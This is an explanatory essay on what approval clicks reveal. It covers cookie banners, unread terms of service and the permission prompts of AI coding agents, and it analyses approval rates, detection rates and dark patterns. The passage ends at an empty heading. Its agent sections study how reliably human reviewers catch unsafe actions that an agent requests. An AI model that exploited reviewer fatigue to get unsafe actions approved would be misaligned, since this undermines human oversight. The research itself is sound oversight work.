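# Consent Clicks, Permission Prompts and What They Show About Human Approval of AI Actions

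## What does an approval rate tell us about the person who approves?

An approval prompt pauses an action until a person allows or refuses it. Most people see several every day, such as when they accept a shop's terms to place an order, let a phone app use the camera, or click past a browser's warning about a suspicious site. More recently, they have begun to answer prompts from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents stop and ask for their user's approval before taking a consequential action.

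Lawmakers and designers rely on these prompts because they assume that a person who approves an action has considered it and agreed to it. Researchers in usable security, the study of how people deal with security and privacy tools, have been testing that assumption for well over a decade.

The cookie banner is probably the most familiar case. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise that person later. A 2009 EU directive required sites to get consent before storing any cookie that the service does not strictly need. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, that consent must be a clear act, freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Few banners at the time let visitors give such consent. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) drew 1,000 banners at random from a collection covering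 the EU's most popular websites and sorted them by the choices they offered. In 68%, the visitor had a single button such as "OK". Nearly 28% had no button at all, and the site treated visitors who kept reading as having agreed. Only 3.2% had both an accept button and a decline button. When "OK" is the only button, everyone who answers approves, so the approval rate is 100% whatever the visitors think.

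The AI agent case looks different on the screen. Claude Code is a coding agent: a developer describes a task, and the agent edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. In manual mode it stops before a command such as npm test, which runs a project's automated checks. The documentation from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, pictures the prompt. It shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and the question whether to proceed. Below that stand four answers:

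- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form
- yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews actions in the person's place
- no

Three of the four options let the command run, and two of those also stop later prompts. "Don't ask again" creates a standing rule that approves a whole class of later actions in advance.

Research on both kinds of prompt uses a few common measures. The approval rate is the share of all requests that people allow. The detection rate is the share of unsafe requests that people refuse, and the false refusal rate is the share of safe requests that people refuse. Prevalence is the share of requests that are unsafe. For security warnings, researchers usually report a click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss to go ahead. This resembles an approval rate, but a browser shows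 a warning only when something already looks wrong, while an agent in manual mode also asks about routine commands.

People may approve with less care over time because of habituation or approval fatigue. Habituation is a weaker response to a stimulus because it has been repeated. Approval fatigue is a decline in care caused by the number of requests and the effort they take. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving." The two often occur together, but a person can habituate to a prompt that takes no effort, and can tire of prompts that all look different.

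### The same 97% from two reviewers

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, and two people each review all of them and refuse 30. One reviewer is careful and refuses all 10 unsafe requests along with 20 safe ones. The other refuses 30 at random, which stops 0.3 unsafe requests on average and none at all nearly three times in four. Both reviewers approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate alone doesn't distinguish them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the same rate for users of its agent.

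| Reviewer | Unsafe refused (of 10) | Safe refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Detection rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Random refuser | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% | 3% | 3.0% |
| Flawless reviewer | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviewer who allows everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

One percentage point separates the flawless reviewer from the one who never refuses. The reason lies in how the approval rate is put together:

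approval rate = 1 − (prevalence × detection rate) − ((1 − prevalence) × false refusal rate)

When 1% of requests are unsafe, the detection rate has a weight of 0.01 in the approval rate and the false refusal rate has a weight of 0.99. The approval rate therefore measures almost entirely how people treat safe requests.

If we know how many requests were unsafe, we can work out the minimum number of unsafe requests the reviewer approved. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were unsafe, 30 refusals could cover at most 30 of them, so a 97% approval rate would mean that at least 70 got through. But all 30 refusals might have been of safe requests, so the rate doesn't prove that the reviewer caught anything. Outside an experiment, the number of unsafe requests is also usually a guess. Anthropic writes that most of its prompts are "likely" for safe commands, and infers from the high approval rate that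 many users click through reflexively. That may well be right, but the rate alone doesn't establish it, because a careful reviewer can also approve 97% of requests.

A detection rate also needs to be reported with a false refusal rate. A reviewer who rejects everything detects every error, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, but would be useless at work.

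### Four tests of a deliberate approval

An approval counts as deliberate here if the person looked at the request, understood it, would have refused it if it had been unsafe, and would have given the same answer if the buttons had been arranged differently. An approval can meet some of these conditions but not others, and each needs its own kind of study.

Eye tracking can measure whether people look at what they approve. In *Designing for Understanding* (Xiao, Wu and Jo, 2026), 48 people, most of them students, signed up for a mock social media service while a device recorded where on the screen their eyes rested. The sign-up led to a privacy policy of about 2,000 words, in one of three layouts. Reading time differed between the layouts, but all three groups later rated their own carefulness at around 5 out of 10. Asking people whether they paid attention is therefore a poor substitute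 for measuring it. Eye tracking doesn't show what readers understood, however, and a short look can be enough. A developer who has allowed `npm test` fifty times knows what it does, so a glance at the familiar line doesn't prove carelessness.

Measuring understanding requires comprehension questions. Participants in the same experiment answered 63% of the questions about the policy correctly, ranging from 87.5% on personalised advertising to 27.1% on two-factor authentication. Those who had looked longer answered somewhat better, but the correlation was only 0.33. With agents, a person may also understand every word of a prompt that leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, attributes 31 of them partly to such prompts. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code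 the script contains. A good comprehension question is therefore about the effect of the action rather than the wording on the screen.

A researcher has to give someone an unsafe request to learn whether they would refuse it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, six of them unsafe by design. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action and little else, refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (a 45% detection rate) and 10 of 120 safe ones (an 8.3% false refusal rate).

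Signal detection theory, a framework for judging how well people tell a signal from noise, turns such a pair of rates into separate measures of skill and inclination. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The measure of skill is sensitivity, written d′:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The random refuser, whose two rates are equal, has a d′ of 0. Pooling the answers of the volunteers who saw the conventional prompt gives a d′ of about 1.3, so they could tell unsafe requests from safe ones fairly well. Part of their trouble was response bias, the theory's term for a leaning towards one answer, in this case approval. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have refused about 74%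 of the unsafe requests, but also about 26% of the safe ones. A prompt that only makes people more suspicious leads them to refuse more requests of both kinds, without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

A suspicious reviewer can also reject an error by luck, without noticing what is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used language models as overseers instead of people, recorded whether an overseer that rejected an error also named the criterion it violated. Studies of human reviewers could do the same by asking reviewers why they refused.

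How often unsafe requests appear also matters. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe, surely far more than a developer meets at work, and people who keep finding trouble may look harder for it. Anthropic instead swapped one clearly dangerous command into each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, changing only the displayed text so that nothing dangerous could run. This is closer to working conditions, but one planted request per person is only enough to estimate a detection rate for the group, not for each individual.

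Such tests are expensive, and regulators will be tempted by cheaper methods. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the staff were trained, but to find out whether the staff catch errors, someone has to show them errors.

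Researchers randomise the layout of consent prompts to test whether the arrangement of the buttons affects people's answers. Utz and colleagues varied the position, choices and wording of a cookie banner on a German shopping site with 82,890 visitors. In the two field experiments of *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), each participant saw several versions of a consent pop-up, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across designs. Removing the opt-out button from a banner's first page can raise consent by 20 to 30 percentage points, according to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on how privacy laws work in practice. When two random groups differ by 20 points, the layout decided the answer for at least 20% of people. The true share may be higher, since people pushed in opposite directions cancel out in the total. An answer that stays the same across layouts doesn't show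 that the person considered it, because a visitor who clicks "accept" out of habit, wherever the button is, also answers consistently.

### Why usage logs alone cannot settle the matter

Companies that run websites and agents hold vast records of what people clicked, but approval rates alone do not show whether those people were careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews in which 400 people assessed pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) that AI agents had submitted on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It compares each person's early approval rate with their later one. Each record holds the reviewer, the agent, the verdict, the time and some details of the change, but this information does not establish whether the change deserved approval. An approval rate that climbs over several months could mean that the reviewer has grown careless, that the agent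 has got better, or that the reviewer has learnt which changes are harmless.

An approval rate also doesn't show why people approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that tool makers should not treat it alone as a wish to have the same decision made automatically in future. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) hypothesizes that developers who get more requests to approve agents' actions review them less carefully, and leaves this for later studies to test.

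Refusals are just as ambiguous. In the banner logs behind *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), desktop visitors rejected all cookies more often when the banner was a pop-up in the bottom-left corner than when it ran along the bottom of the page. The paper suggests that the pop-up may have annoyed people, who closed it with the "X" to get to the page. In a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 76% said that cookie banners annoy them. If that explanation is right, some recorded refusals were no more deliberate than a reflexive "accept".

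Prompt logs also leave out the requests that never reached the person. Claude Code runs many read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking, and each "don't ask again" removes more prompts. If the careful reviewer in the worked example saves standing rules for 900 of the safe requests, all of which they would have allowed anyway, 100 requests remain. The reviewer still refuses the same 30, so the approval rate drops from 97% to 70%, although the reviewer is just as careful as before.

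Answer times help a little when they are logged. Someone who approves a long, unfamiliar command within half a second has hardly read it. But taking longer does not ensure a good decision. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers given the conventional prompt took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision and still approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

Click records are far more useful when a researcher controls what people see. The 82,890 visitors to the German shop left ordinary clickstream data, but the experimenters had decided which banner each visitor saw, so they could attribute a difference between groups to the banner.

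## Do people read the terms they accept?

Terms of service, privacy policies and software licences are standard-form texts. A company writes one version for all its customers, who can accept it or go elsewhere. People can weigh such a text only if they look at it or hear about it from someone who has, and researchers can measure how long people spend looking.

### How many people open the terms

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used browsing records from US households that had installed a program logging each page they visited and how many seconds they stayed. The sample was 45,091 households that had visited the website of at least one of 66 software companies in January 2007. Each company posted its licence agreement on its site, where shoppers could read it before buying but did not have to. The researchers counted any stay of a second or more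 on the licence page as an access, which tends to overstate how many people read the agreement.

Not everyone who visits a software company's site wants to buy something, so the study uses several definitions of a shopper. Among visits to software retailers in which the person viewed at least two pages, 55 of 120,545 (0.05%) included the licence. Among visits that reached the checkout, 5 of 5,509 (0.09%) did. When each person's visits over the month were combined, the highest figure was 0.17%, or about two shoppers in a thousand. Those who did open a retailer's licence kept it on screen for a median of 29 seconds, although the average licence was 2,277 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, and again only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

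The 2009 study left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" to the licence at checkout, so it measures only who goes looking for terms. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* covers people who had to get past the terms to install the product. In its logs from about 2,500 people installing consumer software, the median user spent six seconds on the licence step.

### Experiments with absurd clauses

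Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. The sign-up page used a clickwrap, a button for agreeing to a policy that the user can read only by following a separate link, and 74% of the students accepted the privacy policy this way without opening it. All of the students then had to go through the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, with a median of 14 seconds. The terms contained planted clauses, including one that demanded the user's first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 93% of the students accepted the terms and 98% missed the planted clauses.

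Surveys suggest that older people care more about online privacy, so Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney, to be surgically removed within six months at their own expense. The results were similar: 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, the median time spent on the terms was 32 seconds, and 83.4% accepted them. Only four people mentioned the kidney when asked about their concerns.

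The data don't show whether participants missed the kidney clause or saw it and took it for a joke. Participants were also answering a survey about a website and understood that they could delete the account afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than someone signing up for real. The reading times are stronger evidence that people did not read the terms in full, since 72% of the older group spent a minute or less on a text of 4,741 words.

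Two companies have run cruder versions of the test on real customers by hiding a reward in their terms. The software company PC Pitstop put a clause in its licence offering possible compensation to users who read it and got in touch. *The No-Reading Problem* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) reports that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 prize. *T&Cs on screen*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a company that hid an offer of a free bottle of wine in its privacy policy, where it went unnoticed for months. Someone eventually found each clause, but neither account gives the number of customers, so a reading rate can't be calculated.

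Some of the NameDrop participants also spent time on the documents. Students who declined the privacy policy had spent 30 seconds longer on it than those who agreed, and those who declined the terms had spent 90 seconds longer. In the older group, 22% asked to see the privacy policy, and 37 people kept the terms open for five minutes or more. Yet at least 33 of those 37 did not mention the kidney clause, and the people in this group who refused had not read for noticeably longer than those who accepted. Of the 83 who refused the terms, at least 79 did not mention the clause. They may have had other good reasons to refuse, but their refusals don't show that they had noticed it.

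People who notice a bad clause may still accept it. Jeff Sovern, writing about an early draft of the student study, notes that nine students objected to the first-born clause but, according to the draft, still signed up. The later version reports 93% acceptance rather than 100%, so some of the nine may have refused.

People read more when the text is short and already in front of them. Steinfeld (2016), in *I agree to the terms and conditions*, tracked people's eyes as they responded to a request to accept a privacy policy. When the page had only a checkbox and a link, almost 80% of 64 participants ticked the box without opening the link. Another group saw the 451-word policy itself and spent close to a minute on it, enough to read a little over half at the usual 250 words a minute. The median older adult on NameDrop stayed long enough to read about 3% of the terms. People may well read more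 carefully in front of an eye tracker than at home, but the gap is so large that the length of the text probably explains some of it. Layout seems to matter less. Xiao and colleagues found that guided layouts made reading more efficient but did not consistently improve comprehension.

Surveys alone would suggest that people read more than they do. Respondents in *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) rated how often they accept terms before reading them at 7.06 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The older adults in the NameDrop study reported spending more than 16 minutes on Facebook's and Instagram's privacy policies when they joined, but those who opened NameDrop's policy spent a median of 24 seconds on it. People do seem to know roughly whether they read more or less than others. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026), a randomised experiment, participants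 in one group who admitted not fully reading the policy had spent 6.5 seconds on it, compared with a group average of 18.6 seconds.

### Is it rational not to read?

Reading a contract costs time, and it pays only if it leads the reader to do something different. Several things must hold for that to happen. The text has to contain an unwelcome term, the situation that the term covers has to be reasonably likely to arise, and the reader has to have an alternative, since the company will not rewrite the contract for one customer. Reading is therefore worthwhile when

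chance that reading changes the decision × value of the change > reading time × value of the reader's time

Legal scholars have long used this reasoning to explain why people ignore fine print, and the computer scientist Cormac Herley has applied it to security advice. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British research company, lists unexpected costs and the unintended sharing of personal data among the harms that readers might avoid. But reading any single contract may give them only a small chance of doing so.

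McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), put numbers on the cost. They asked what would happen if every American internet user read, once a year, the privacy policy of each site they visited. The middle estimate goes like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per policy | 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute | 10 minutes |
| Policies a year, at work | 59 sites a month × 12 × 0.66 | 467 |
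| Policies a year, at home | 112 sites a month × 12 × 0.74 | 995 |
| Hours per person | 1,462 policies × 10 minutes | 244 hours |
| Value of the time at work | 467 × 10 minutes × $35.86 an hour | $2,791 |
| Value of the time at home | 995 × 10 minutes × $4.48 an hour | $743 |
| Yearly cost per person | $2,791 + $743 | $3,534 |
| Yearly cost for the country | $3,534 × 221 million users | $781 billion |

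The word count comes from the policies of 75 popular websites. The monthly numbers of sites come from Nielsen, an audience measurement firm, and the factors 0.66 and 0.74 allow for people returning to the same sites. The result is about 40 minutes of reading a day. McDonald and Cranor's conclusion gives 201 hours a year, but their table and inputs give 244. The average wage at the time was $17.93 an hour. They valued an hour of work at twice that, to include the employer's overheads, and an hour of leisure at a quarter of it, in line with studies of what people will pay to save time. People who only skimmed for the answer to one question would still need 154 hours a year, worth $2,226.

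The weakest part of McDonald and Cranor's estimate is probably the number of sites a person visits in a year. They had only weekly and monthly counts, so they assumed that people return to old sites from month to month about as much as they do from week to week. If people return more than that, 1,462 policies is too many. The one check they found was a study of 25 people who each visited 390 different sites over an average of 105 days, or about 1,350 a year at that pace, though the 25 were acquaintances of the researchers and perhaps unusually heavy users. The dollar total also depends heavily on the price of working time, which makes up 79% of it.

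McDonald and Cranor compare this cost with what readers think they have to lose. In a small pilot study, some internet users said that their only serious risk online was losing up to $50 if someone stole their credit card details. The yearly cost of reading is 70 times that, and even the lowest estimate for skimming, $1,140, is 23 times as much. McDonald and Cranor suspect that these users underestimate the risks to their privacy. That is plausible, but users who recognized the risks could still do little about them. They could compare the policies of three booksellers, at perhaps double the total reading cost, but some sites, such as Wikipedia, have no direct substitute.

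Even with these figures, reading a particular policy can be rational. Ten minutes at home cost 75 cents on McDonald and Cranor's valuation, so if reading for that long has a one in a hundred chance of steering someone away from a harm, it is worthwhile when the harm exceeds $75. A sensible person would therefore skip most terms and read the few where something might be wrong. The software shoppers leaned that way, as they were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had less of a reputation to go on. But even for free software, only 0.14% of visits included the licence, so whatever selection took place, shoppers left nearly every contract unread.

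The texts people face now also take much longer than ten minutes to read. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured the terms and privacy policies of 70 digital services and found that those of 57 services take an hour or more to read. People have a stronger reason to skip texts of that length.

People may not reason this way. The older adults on NameDrop said that they were in a hurry, that policies were boring, and that ignoring them was a "habit." Someone may have sensibly decided years ago that terms are not worth reading, and may now press "agree" without asking whether this contract is an exception. Records of reading time would look the same for that person and for someone who never thought about it.

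### Can a few readers protect everyone else?

Skipping the terms may be rational for each person, and it might also be harmless if enough other people read them. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this case in 1979, in what became known as the informed minority argument. A seller who offers everyone the same contract can't tell readers from non-readers. If enough readers would walk away from bad terms, the seller does better by offering good terms to everyone, including those who never read them. Lawyers and economists have used the argument ever since to oppose regulation of standard contracts.

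How many readers are enough depends on what good terms cost. Suppose that a program sells at price p, that good terms add a cost k per copy, and that a share r of shoppers read the terms and refuse to buy if they are bad. Leaving other costs aside, good terms earn p − k from every shopper, while bad terms earn p from the share 1 − r who don't walk away. The seller gains from good terms when

p − k > (1 − r) × p, which simplifies to r > k ÷ p

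If good terms cost a seller a fifth of the price, the seller has a financial reason to offer them only if at least a fifth of shoppers would read bad terms and refuse to buy. The share of readers must be higher if the product costs money to produce, or if some readers dislike the terms but buy anyway.

Bakos and colleagues made a rough estimate of k, the cost of good terms as a share of the software's price, from the price of a year's maintenance and support, which many licences include or withhold. The median across 520 products was 20%. At that cost, 20% of shoppers would have to read the terms for good ones to be worth offering, about 200 times the 0.1% or so that they observed. For a $50 program with 1,000 shoppers, good terms would cost the seller $10,000, while bad terms would drive away one or two readers and lose at most $100 in sales. An upper bound on the share of readers, which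 assumes that every non-reading shopper went on to the checkout, is only 1.37%.

The test is weaker for clauses that cost the seller little. By the same formula, one reader in a thousand is enough to make a seller offer a fairer term if that term costs less than 0.1% of the price. Bakos and colleagues concede that a fairer clause on settling disputes might cost that little, but they doubt that a seller would rewrite it for one buyer in a thousand. They are probably right, though browsing records can't confirm a judgement about sellers. The figures also describe one market in 2007, and buyers of a mortgage or an insurance policy may read more because they have far more at stake.

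Buyers might also learn about terms from reviews or the news, but in the 148,552 visits in the browsing data, only three shoppers opened a page with information about licence terms on any of 25 popular technology and consumer sites. Publicity can still reach people who were not looking. When Facebook changed its terms to keep its licence over content that users had deleted, nobody seemed to notice until a consumer blog publicised the change. More than 38,000 users then joined a group to protest. Such pressure, or concern for reputation, might explain why an earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 software licences found nearly all of them harsher on buyers than the default legal rules, but not all as harsh as the law would allow.

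### Should unread terms bind?

One response is to make terms easier to find. When Bakos and colleagues wrote, the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, had just approved principles requiring software sellers to post their licences on their websites. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor, replied that rules about the "opportunity to read" are useless or even dangerous, because people don't read however easy it becomes. The browsing data support the claim that such rules are useless, since all 66 companies in the sample already posted their licences. Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider later argued that mandated disclosure in general fails as a method of regulation, partly because each new notice competes for attention with all the others.

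Marotta-Wurgler (2012) argues in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that defenders of disclosure must show both that it makes more people read and that reading then affects what they decide. The evidence on the first condition is mostly discouraging. An analysis by Marotta-Wurgler and Chen, cited by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, found that clickwraps did not get people to engage more with the terms. Steinfeld's participants did read more when the policy was on the page, but that policy was a tenth of the length of NameDrop's terms. McDonald and Cranor's estimates of reading time suggest that people could not keep up if a rule put every contract on the screen in full.

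Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz propose that sellers warn consumers only of terms that are worse than consumers expect. Schwartz also helped devise the informed minority argument. On NameDrop, the proposal might have meant a one-line warning about the kidney clause. It fits the argument that reading terms isn't worth the time, because a short list of surprises takes seconds to read and each item has a fair chance of changing the reader's mind. But someone would have to find out what consumers expect, and the warnings would not cover terms that people have come to expect and still dislike, such as the sale of their data.

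Schwarcz, Logue and Marquez Alcala (2026) argue that making standard terms more readable can restrain firms even if most consumers never read the terms. The Facebook protest fits this view, since a single attentive reader with an audience set it off. Researchers have separately tested whether shortened and redesigned notices help ordinary people who do look at them.

Courts often enforce terms that nobody read. American contract law puts a duty to read on the buyer, and courts ask whether the buyer had fair notice of the terms and a chance to look at them. Eric Goldman's blog post *Consumers Who Don't Read "Clickwraps" Are Still Bound By Them* describes a recent case in which a customer of Everlywell, a company that sells tests, said she had not read its terms. The court held her to them because a conspicuous checkbox had put her on notice. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook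 enforced a licence that came inside a software box. He reasoned that a buyer who disliked the terms could return the product, and that competition between sellers protects consumers better than judges who rewrite contracts. Standard forms also spare both sides from negotiating every sale. That benefit would be hard to preserve if buyers could escape any contract by not reading it.

The competition argument depends on buyers reading the terms or on sellers protecting their reputations. The browsing records suggest that few buyers read the terms, so the argument rests mainly on reputation. Judges can strike out a term as unconscionable if the buyer had no meaningful chance to agree to it and it is so one-sided that it would shock an informed buyer. A judge would surely strike out NameDrop's kidney clause. Several states also forbid particular terms outright, such as clauses that force consumers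 to sue in a distant court.

Critics think this protects too little. In 1983 Todd Rakoff, a contract scholar, proposed that courts should presume such terms invalid, rather than presume them binding and strike out the worst. In *Boilerplate* (2013), Margaret Jane Radin argues that clicking on an unread text should not be called consent at all. She thinks the practice weakens the idea that contracts rest on voluntary agreement and lets companies use private forms to take away rights that legislatures have granted, such as the right to go to court. Her objection would stand even if informed minorities existed and kept the terms reasonable, because people who have not read a contract have not chosen its terms, even if the terms are fair. Defenders of enforcement can answer that buyers choose the product and knowingly leave the rest to the seller. This is plausible for terms buyers would have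 expected, but much less so for terms that would have surprised them.

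## Do cookie banners record what people want?

Courts often hold people to contract terms they never read, but EU law is stricter about websites that want to track their visitors. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Midas Nouwens and colleagues explain what the GDPR's conditions for consent mean for banners. Continuing to browse does not count as consent. Leaving a pre-ticked box ticked doesn't count either, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019. Visitors must be able to agree to one purpose, such as audience statistics, without agreeing to another, such as advertising. The site has to name every company that will use the data, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In a dispute, the site has to prove that the visitor consented.

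*Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns* (Bielova, 2022) points out that the GDPR's conditions are general and leave sites plenty of room to try out designs. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they did not mean to make. National regulators have added some detail. The UK's Information Commissioner treats a banner that emphasises "agree" over "reject" as non-compliant. Austria's data protection authority requires refusing to be as easy as accepting, according to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*.

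To measure compliance, Nouwens and colleagues reduced the law to three tests that software can run. Consent had to take a clear action, rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting everything, and optional boxes had to start out empty. In September 2019 they checked 680 popular UK sites that used consent pop-ups from one of five large suppliers. Only 11.8% passed all three tests. Half of the sites had no "reject all" button, 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance, and 32.5% treated something other than a clear answer as consent, including 16.8% that treated simply visiting the site as consent.

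The true rate of compliance was probably lower, because the software could not assess wording or colour. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used the supplier Quantcast, whose pop-ups listed a median of 542 companies that might receive the visitor's data. Quantcast has reported that over 90% of users consent. Experiments can show how much of a consent rate like that is due to the pop-up's design.

### Who answers at all

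Utz and colleagues first tested the banner's position. They showed 14,135 visitors to the German shop the same question, with equally prominent "accept" and "decline" buttons, in one of six places on the screen. When the banner was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors responded, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar along the top. A box in the corner was more likely to cover the text that people had come to read, which is probably why more of them responded.

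In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked said the notice was distracting them from the page, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy; they could give more than one reason. Of the 49 who had not clicked, 20 had not noticed the banner. About 85% of the shop's visitors normally left within ten seconds, so many of them may never have considered the question. A site that counts silence as agreement would record everyone who did not click as having consented.

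### Ticked boxes and highlighted buttons

In their second experiment, Utz and colleagues tested nine banner designs on 36,530 visitors. Two of the designs listed the same categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with boxes that were empty in one design and already ticked in the other. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 83.55% of 1,380 accepted when the boxes were already ticked, and 0.16% of 1,239 (two people) accepted when they were empty.

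Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie banners, gave the researchers records of more than 3 million decisions on about 2,000 sites. The acceptance rate was 98.84% when the boxes were already ticked and 5.59% when they were empty. Cookiebot's customers chose their own designs, so this was not an experiment, but the pattern is the same.

Neither version of the banner measures what visitors wanted. The quickest way to dismiss either one was to submit the boxes as they stood, so a person in a hurry counts as accepting if the boxes were ticked and as refusing if they were not. The median visitor answered in seven or eight seconds. The percentages also leave out people who made a mixed choice or did not answer. Among everyone who saw ticked boxes, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything. About 227 people did take the trouble to untick every box before submitting.

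Ticking the boxes in advance changes both what the site suggests and how many clicks a refusal takes. To isolate the effect of the suggestion, a researcher has to keep the number of clicks equal and change only which button stands out. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) did this in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, using a browser extension that put their own consent pop-ups on the sites participants visited. The extension picked one of six designs at random for each participant and site, and tried to enforce the participant's choice. Participants first visited sites the researchers had selected, then browsed as usual for a week. Greying out every option except "accept all" raised acceptance by less than 2%, and putting "accept all" first raised it by 2% to 3.3%.

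In an earlier field experiment, a default button shifted acceptance by about five percentage points in a dialog that roughly half of users accepted. Highlighting one answer therefore seems to have only a small effect when both are one click away. The much larger effect of pre-ticked boxes probably comes from the extra clicks needed to untick them, or from people not noticing the ticks.

Utz and colleagues write that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively consent to third-party cookies if sites followed the GDPR's principles. In the neutral design of Farronato and colleagues, which had no dark patterns, 55% of participants accepted all cookies during their ordinary browsing. The results differ at least partly because the two teams treated different designs as neutral. In the study by Utz and colleagues, shop visitors who saw empty boxes had to tick each category to accept everything, so accepting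 was harder than refusing.

### The cost of one more click

Nouwens and colleagues directly tested the effect of making refusal take extra effort. They recruited 40 people in the United States, most of them students, and installed an extension that added a consent pop-up to every fourth page participants visited. Each participant saw each design four times.

When the "reject all" button moved from the first page of the pop-up to the second, acceptance rose by 22.0 percentage points if the pop-up blocked the site and by 23.1 if it was a banner that people could ignore. People could still reach the button with one more click, but they gave 93.1% of all answers without going past the first page.

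Some of that increase may have come from people who knew they could refuse but decided it wasn't worth the click. Others didn't know they could refuse. Participants complained afterwards that the pop-up had "forced them to accept", although the other options were on the second page.

In a larger study, Farronato and colleagues also found that hiding the "reject all" button had the largest effect of the designs they tested. It lowered the probability of rejecting by 17.1% on sites the researchers selected, and by only 9.4% when people browsed as usual. The study is still a preliminary draft, but the smaller effect in normal browsing is a reason not to treat 22 points as the general effect of an extra click.

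Acceptance fell by 8.8 points when the first page of the pop-up listed the purposes of the tracking, and by 20.0 points when it listed the companies involved. However, the list of companies mixed well-known names with unfamiliar foreign ones and strings of gibberish, so the odd names rather than the detail may have put some people off. People selected particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers (1.3%), although the GDPR requires consent to be specific.

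### Habits learned on other sites

People may also accept because they have accepted so many similar dialogs elsewhere. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), the earlier field experiment that measured the effect of the default button, tested this by showing 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely users were to accept. Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made them less likely to consent, although research in social psychology suggests that polite requests get more people to agree.

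Böhme and Köpsell conclude that people had become used to dialogs they must accept before going on, and responded to this one the same way. They used response times, and whether people opened the online help, as signs that someone had thought about the request. Of the cookie and consent experiments here, theirs comes closest to isolating habit, because neither a preset answer nor an extra click can explain the effect of the wording.

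Another explanation is that a button label stressing free choice tells people they may refuse, which many are unsure about. When Utz and colleagues asked what would happen after clicking "decline", 28 of 94 people expected to lose access to the site, and only 4 said explicitly that they could continue. People who answer an optional survey are not typical, but if the mistaken belief that declining blocks access is common, some users may have accepted because of it rather than out of habit. The belief may come from sites that do shut people out, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

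Wording had less effect on responses to the later cookie banners. In their third experiment, with 32,225 visitors, Utz and colleagues varied whether the banner mentioned "cookies" or "your data" and whether it linked to the privacy policy. The choice of words made only a small difference, and the link had no significant effect on how many people responded. Unlike the 2010 dialogs, these versions did not differ in what the buttons implied about the freedom to refuse.

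### Do people stand by their answers?

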